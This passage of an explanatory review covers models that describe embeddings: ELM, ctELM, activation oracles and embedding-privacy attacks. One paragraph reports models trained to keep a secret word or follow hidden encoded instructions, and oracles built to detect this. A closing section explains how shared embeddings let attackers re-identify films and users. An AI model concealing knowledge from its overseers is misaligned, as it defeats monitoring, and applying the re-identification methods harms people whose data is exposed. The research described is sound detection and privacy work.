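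Ondov and colleagues used five tasks: reproduce the abstract, write one section of it, summarise it in plain language, list five things two trials have in common, and list five differences between them. The first two use the real text as the target, so unlike the film tasks, their training data has no errors introduced by another model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the targets for the other three. Two physicians rated a sample of its summaries without knowing who had written them, and the scores did not differ significantly from those for expert-written summaries.

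With 1.2 million training examples, semantic consistency on reproduced abstracts was 0.86 after one-stage training and 0.87 after two-stage training. Two-stage training took 26 hours on a single H100 processor instead of 13, and a second pass of one-stage training also reached 0.87. With 190,000 examples the gap was larger, 0.83 against 0.86, so training the adapter first, as two-stage training does, seems to help most when data is scarce. Ondov and colleagues also trained small add-on matrices instead of changing the language model's original weights, which may have made one-stage training more stable than it was at Google. The number of tasks made little difference, with one, three and five tasks all giving 0.83 when the total number of examples stayed at 190,000.

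The choice of model mattered more. In the same one-stage setup, Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.76 with 1 billion parameters and 0.79 with 4 billion, compared with 0.86 for Llama. A version of Gemma with extra medical training reached 0.81. Replacing the general-purpose text encoder with a smaller biomedical one lowered Llama's score to 0.81.

Ondov and colleagues compared ctELM with Vec2Text, which scored 0.70 as published and 0.77 after more training on the abstracts. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced Vec2Text's main results but found it sensitive to text length. The abstracts average 304 tokens, but the published Vec2Text models were trained on at most 128. Ondov and colleagues therefore also had Vec2Text decode each section from its own embedding and joined the results, which raised its score to 0.82. Vec2Text then had several embeddings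 per abstract and ctELM had only one, but Vec2Text's underlying model is also far smaller, with about 235 million parameters.

It is hard to tell how much difference in quality there is between scores of 0.82 and 0.87. According to the documentation page *bge base en*, an earlier version of the encoder that Ondov and colleagues used gives scores between about 0.6 and 1, so even unrelated sentences score above 0.5. The newer version they used reduces this problem.

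They also had a language model judge the outputs, and its scores are more revealing. It rated how well each output matched the original trial's condition, study design, treatment and participants. ctELM scored 0.34 out of 1 and Vec2Text 0.26. For fluency, ctELM scored 0.92 and Vec2Text 0.29. When the researchers read 25 outputs from each system, they found that ctELM made errors that are small in an embedding space but serious in medicine. It tended to replace a drug with a close relative (tropisetron became granisetron, another drug against nausea), get patient numbers wrong (463 became 1,000), and leave out one arm of a three-arm study.

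To test descriptions of hypothetical trials, the researchers averaged the embeddings of random pairs of abstracts. One pair combined a study of melatonin for irritable bowel syndrome with a study of who responds to clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia. From the midpoint, ctELM generated the aim of a new trial, which was to determine whether patients with irritable bowel syndrome respond better to an antidepressant if they have depressive symptoms. Semantic consistency was only 0.02 to 0.04 lower for midpoints than for real abstracts.

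Two medically qualified experts then saw pairs of abstracts, one real and one generated, and had to pick out the real one. They mistook ctELM's abstracts from midpoints for the real ones in 44% of 50 pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. They made the same mistake with Vec2Text's abstracts in 2% of 50 pairs, although Vec2Text had the easier job of reconstructing real abstracts. With so few pairs, the 44% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Both experts were also co-authors of the paper, though the order within each pair was random. GPT-4o, given the same task, chose ctELM's abstracts 40% of the time and Vec2Text's 1%. The test measures whether an abstract is believable, not whether it matches the midpoint.

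The CAV experiment is a more direct test than the one on films, because a film text could land close to the shifted vector without being any funnier. Ondov and colleagues made one direction for the sex of a trial's participants and another for their age. For each direction, they collected 50 real abstracts, 25 from each group, and had GPT-4o rewrite every one for the opposite group, so that the two sets differed in little besides sex or age. They then moved the embeddings of other trials along these directions, had ctELM write abstracts from the results, and used GPT-4o to extract the participants' sex or age.

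The participants changed as intended, and the change was complete at α of about 1 or −1, with some loss of semantic consistency. With smaller steps, changing sex produced a mixture of all-male trials, all-female trials, and trials that included both sexes or mentioned neither. Changing age produced some participants between childhood and old age and others at both extremes.

Ondov and colleagues regard such models as specific to the texts and tasks they were trained on, and don't know whether ctELM would work on full articles or clinical notes. All their embeddings came from text, so their results have no bearing on the user profiles ELM produced from ratings alone. They also accept that Vec2Text might do better with a larger model. They say it would take deep expertise in the field to judge whether a generated combination of drug, disease and population deserves a real trial. Moving a trial's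 embedding along a CAV could also add children or pregnant women to the trial, and an automated system may not account for their additional legal protections.

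## What a description shows about the vector

Suppose ELM receives a film's vector and writes that the film is about a young man who trains a racehorse, and that turns out to be right. It is tempting to conclude that the vector contains the racehorse and that the system behind the vector takes it into account. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The text depends on the vector, so a different vector would have led to a different text.
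2. The text fits the vector.
3. The details in the text come from the vector, and the language model did not fill them in.
4. The system that made the vector uses those details.

The experiments by Tennenholtz and colleagues support the first two. They do not separate the vector's contribution from the language model's, or test whether any recommender uses the details.

### Dependence and fit

The only information ELM receives about a film is its vector, so it could hardly write summaries that fit the plot without using that vector. ctELM, the version for clinical trials, provides more direct evidence, because moving a trial's vector along a direction for sex changed the sex of the participants in the text ctELM generated.

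Some tasks are much easier than others to pass with a text that would suit almost any film. One training target lists five strengths of *The Very Thought of You* (1944): a heartwarming love story, well-developed characters, beautiful cinematography, good pacing and a message of hope. Another lists the faults of *3 Idiots* (2009) as excessive length, annoying characters, a predictable plot, juvenile humour and a neat ending. Raters gave ELM's own lists of strengths 0.84 and its lists of faults 0.81 for fit with the plot, but lists like these would fit thousands of films. User profiles can be just as generic. The target for the *Die Hard 2* fan includes a liking for strong plots and good soundtracks and a dislike of predictable films, which is true of most people.

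A control would show how much this matters, but the paper has no comparison with a generic text or with a text about the wrong film. One could compute

average of cos(P(o), w) − average of cos(P(o), w′),

where the first term is the usual semantic consistency and w′ is the vector of another film picked at random. If the summaries scored 0.91 against their own films and 0.85 against random ones, only 0.06 of the score would reflect the particular film.

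### Errors in the training texts

A text can also fit the vector and be wrong about the film. PaLM 2-L wrote the film targets from titles alone, and for obscure films it seems to have guessed. Its target for *Melbourne* (2014) describes friends on a road trip to that city and complains of a slow pace. According to The Irish Times' *Melbourne review* (2015), the film is an Iranian drama about a couple packing to leave for Australia. It is set almost entirely in their Tehran apartment, and none of it takes place in Melbourne. The target also proposes more suspense, but the programme note in UCLA Film & Television Archive's *Melbourne* calls the film nail-biting. Another target recommends *Houston, We Have a Problem!* (2016) as a documentary about Apollo 13 that interviews the astronauts, but the film is a Slovenian mockumentary about a secret sale of Yugoslavia's space programme to the United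 States.

The effect of such errors depends on where the plot descriptions behind the vectors came from, which the paper doesn't make clear. If the vector for *Melbourne* also came from PaLM 2-L's text, it may represent a road trip. ELM could then describe the vector perfectly and get a high consistency score. Raters might also miss the error, because they usually judged ELM's texts against the same reference data. If the plots came from an accurate source, the vector represents the Tehran apartment, and training teaches ELM to describe it as a road trip.

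One bad training pair among roughly 1.5 million has little effect, but many guessed targets have more. For vectors in some region of the space, let p(o) be the share whose target is text o, and q(o) the probability that the model outputs o. The average loss, −Σ p(o) log q(o), is smallest when q equals p. If 30% of the targets in that region contain invented plots, the model with the lowest loss will invent plots there about 30% of the time. Its descriptions will also sound confident, since none of the film samples in the paper includes a statement that PaLM 2-L lacked information about the film.

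In one Amazon sample, the profile describes a woman with a large head who has trouble finding hats, and adds that she wears a women's size 11/12 or men's size 10 shoe. The two reviews printed above the profile are the same hat review repeated, so PaLM 2-L's input may well have included a shoe review that the paper left out by mistake.

Even if the shoe size is correct, it is a poor training target. PaLM 2-L wrote the profile from reviews, but ELM has to reproduce it from a vector computed only from ratings. Write S for the shoe size, R for the ratings, w for the vector and o for ELM's text about a user it has never seen. Each step works only from the one before, so a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

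I(S; o) ≤ I(S; w) ≤ I(S; R),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. ELM's text cannot reveal more about the shoe size than the ratings do. The most that training can teach ELM is which sizes are common among people with similar ratings. A size in one of its profiles would look like a fact about the user but would really be a guess from the average.

### Where the details come from

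The language model may have read about a real film during its original training, so its description can include facts that didn't come from the vector. The vector can then work like a book's ISBN, which anyone with a catalogue can use to look up the plot, although the number contains none of it. The film targets encourage ELM to use vectors this way, because the targets contain what PaLM 2-L could write from a title. An ELM that reproduced every target perfectly would be using each vector in place of the film's title.

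A hypothetical film has no plot to look up, but the model's memory of real films can still interfere with its description. In ELM's story for the midpoint between *I, Robot* and *Forrest Gump*, the hero's full name is Charlie Baileygates, the same as Jim Carrey's character in *Me, Myself & Irene* (2000). The text alone doesn't show whether the midpoint lies near that comedy or the language model added the name by association.

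Researchers could test whether the details in ELM's descriptions come from the vector by writing plots for films that don't exist, embedding them with the same encoder, and counting how many of the invented details appear in the descriptions. The vector would be the language model's only source for those details. Researchers have run experiments of this kind in work on reading the internal activations of language models.

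### Reading another model's activations

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering, in plain language, questions about a language model's activations. They ran a target model on conversations that instructed it to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. They then trained a second model to use the target model's activations to answer questions about it, such as what its tone was.

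Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to more varied training data. They used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment is positive), and predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the point where the activations were taken. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at an early layer the procedure changes each placeholder's activation h to

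h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the activation to be read. This keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h.

Like ELM, the oracle is a language model trained to discuss a vector placed in its prompt. ELM's vectors come from a different system and need an adapter, while the oracle's come from a model of its own kind. The researchers can also train the target model on a new fact and check whether the oracle detects it.

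Karvonen and colleagues did this with 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the text that produced the activations, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from any model with such extra training. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another task, a 70-billion-parameter model followed hidden instructions, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. That result is weaker evidence because the prompt contained the instructions in encoded form. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did no better than having the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is...".

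Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such readers reveal anything beyond the input text. They first gave a LatentQA-trained reader activations from texts that mention, for example, a country, and asked it for the country's currency. With Llama 3, the reader averaged 64% over six such tasks, and so did the same model without that training when given only the text. With Ministral, the reader averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%. The tasks therefore could not show that the reader had learned anything about the target model's own knowledge.

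They then trained target models on biographies of invented people and asked a reader about those people. When names and attributes went together as they tend to in real life, the LatentQA-trained reader got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. When both names and attributes were made up, the reader got no answers right for any of six attributes, although the target model had learned them, so it had apparently been inferring its answers from the names.

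The zero could also mean that the activations held little about these facts. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple classifier trained on the activations got only 18% to 38% right. But Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, with a reader trained on the made-up biographies and a target that was not. A faithful reader should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten answers, but this one scored 12% to 45%. The score for country is close to chance, but the 45% for favourite food suggests that the reader's answers came from its own training.

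Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles recovered biographical facts that the target model had learned in extra training, so broader training may help. But the oracles are still hard to rely on. In trials on reasoning problems with the released oracle for Qwen3-32B, a language model judged 49% of the oracle's 77 answers vague or generic. Another trial compared identical phrases taken from solutions to complete problems and from solutions to problems with a missing measurement. The oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases, which suggests that it relied mostly on the words.

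The same risk applies to ELM for films that its language model can already describe. An easy test would be to compare how much of the plot PaLM 2-XS gets right from the title alone with how much ELM gets right from the vector.

### Splitting the vector into named parts

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, took the opposite approach at Amazon. They divide a user's vector into parts first and bring in a language model only to name them. They assume that a user's vector u is roughly a weighted sum of directions for behavioural modes, for example 0.7 times "dog lover" plus 0.3 times "new parent". A sparse autoencoder looks for those directions. It computes

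ŵ = ReLU(W_enc u + b) and û = W_dec ŵ,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, ŵ lists the amount of each part, and the columns of W_dec are the directions. Training minimises

‖û − u‖² + λ Σ ŵ_j.

The first term makes the parts add up to the original vector, and the second keeps most of the amounts at zero. A language model then compares the histories of users who have a lot of one part with those of users who have none, and names the part.

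To test this against a known answer, they simulated 100,000 shoppers, each with two to six of 75 modes, and had a language model write purchase histories to match. They trained a recommender on the histories and took the user vectors from it. The autoencoder found 73 of the 75 directions, where a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the true direction. It was less accurate about how much of each mode a user had. Its estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 with the true amounts, while the best possible linear method would reach 0.78. The simulation also assumes that people are mixtures of a few modes, which may not be true of real shoppers.

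The researchers used plain-language queries to search the real purchases of 5,027 Americans for people who had recently had a baby or moved house. The system picked the relevant parts by name and ranked people by how much of those parts each person had. People who fit the query were 5.3 times as common at the top of the ranking as in the whole group, versus 2.1 times for a search that compared the query with the categories people had bought from. The correct answers came from a survey, so the test checks the names without relying on a language model's opinion.

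This method measures how much it misses. On MovieLens, the parts accounted for 96% to 97% of the variation in the user vectors, while an ELM profile gives no indication of what it leaves out. However, each user has about 80 active parts, so the description is a long list of names such as "Low-quality 1990s action blockbuster". The names are also limited by the item titles and categories that the language model saw. ELM, by contrast, can describe a vector in a few sentences, compare two films, or make up a plot.

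Separate parts also make it possible to test whether a recommender uses a detail. Let v be a direction of length one. Removing it from a film's vector q gives q − (v · q)v, which lowers the predicted rating for a user with vector p by

(v · q)(v · p).

In the toy film space, with the "funny" direction at (0.8, 0.6), removing that direction lowers Gus's predicted rating for *Dumb and Dumber* by 1.14 × 1.28 = 1.46, from about 5 stars to 3.5. The prediction for him therefore depends heavily on that direction. For a user at (0.6, −0.8), removing it changes nothing. The same test would work on the user vectors in the ELM paper, where a dot product predicts the ratings. It would not work on the film vectors, because they came from a text encoder and the paper does not use them for recommendations.

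### What readable vectors give away

Companies often share embeddings with outside firms, assuming that nobody can read them. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, tested that assumption on vectors made from descriptions of films and books. Their attacker has the vectors, knows which encoder made them, and uses it to embed a list of candidate titles, or descriptions that a language model wrote. The attacker then ranks the candidates by cosine similarity to each vector. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer. Positions of 1, 2 and 4 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58.

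These are the scores for one popular encoder with 5,000 candidate films:

| Text behind the vector | Attacker uses titles | Attacker uses generated descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Title and plot | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Plot only | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Plot rewritten without names or other identifiers | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The values in the middle row were 0.58 and 0.60 with book synopses instead of film plots. Rewriting the plots gave better protection but made the vectors less useful for predicting ratings.

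ELM's film vectors also come from text, so they probably identify many films too, which would let a language model recall the rest of the plot. The attack could also provide the control that ELM lacks, by embedding ELM's description of a film and checking how high the right film ranks. The results do not apply to vectors learned only from ratings.

Beková and Alves also found that an attacker who knows a few of a person's film ratings can often pick out that person's full record by matching similar films with the same rating. Rewriting the plots made this much harder only when the attacker had nothing but titles.

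User vectors can expose people more directly. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that their method makes it easier for anyone with the vectors and some example histories to infer sensitive traits, such as a recent life event. A company can also use the named parts to find the sensitive directions and remove them before sharing the vectors.
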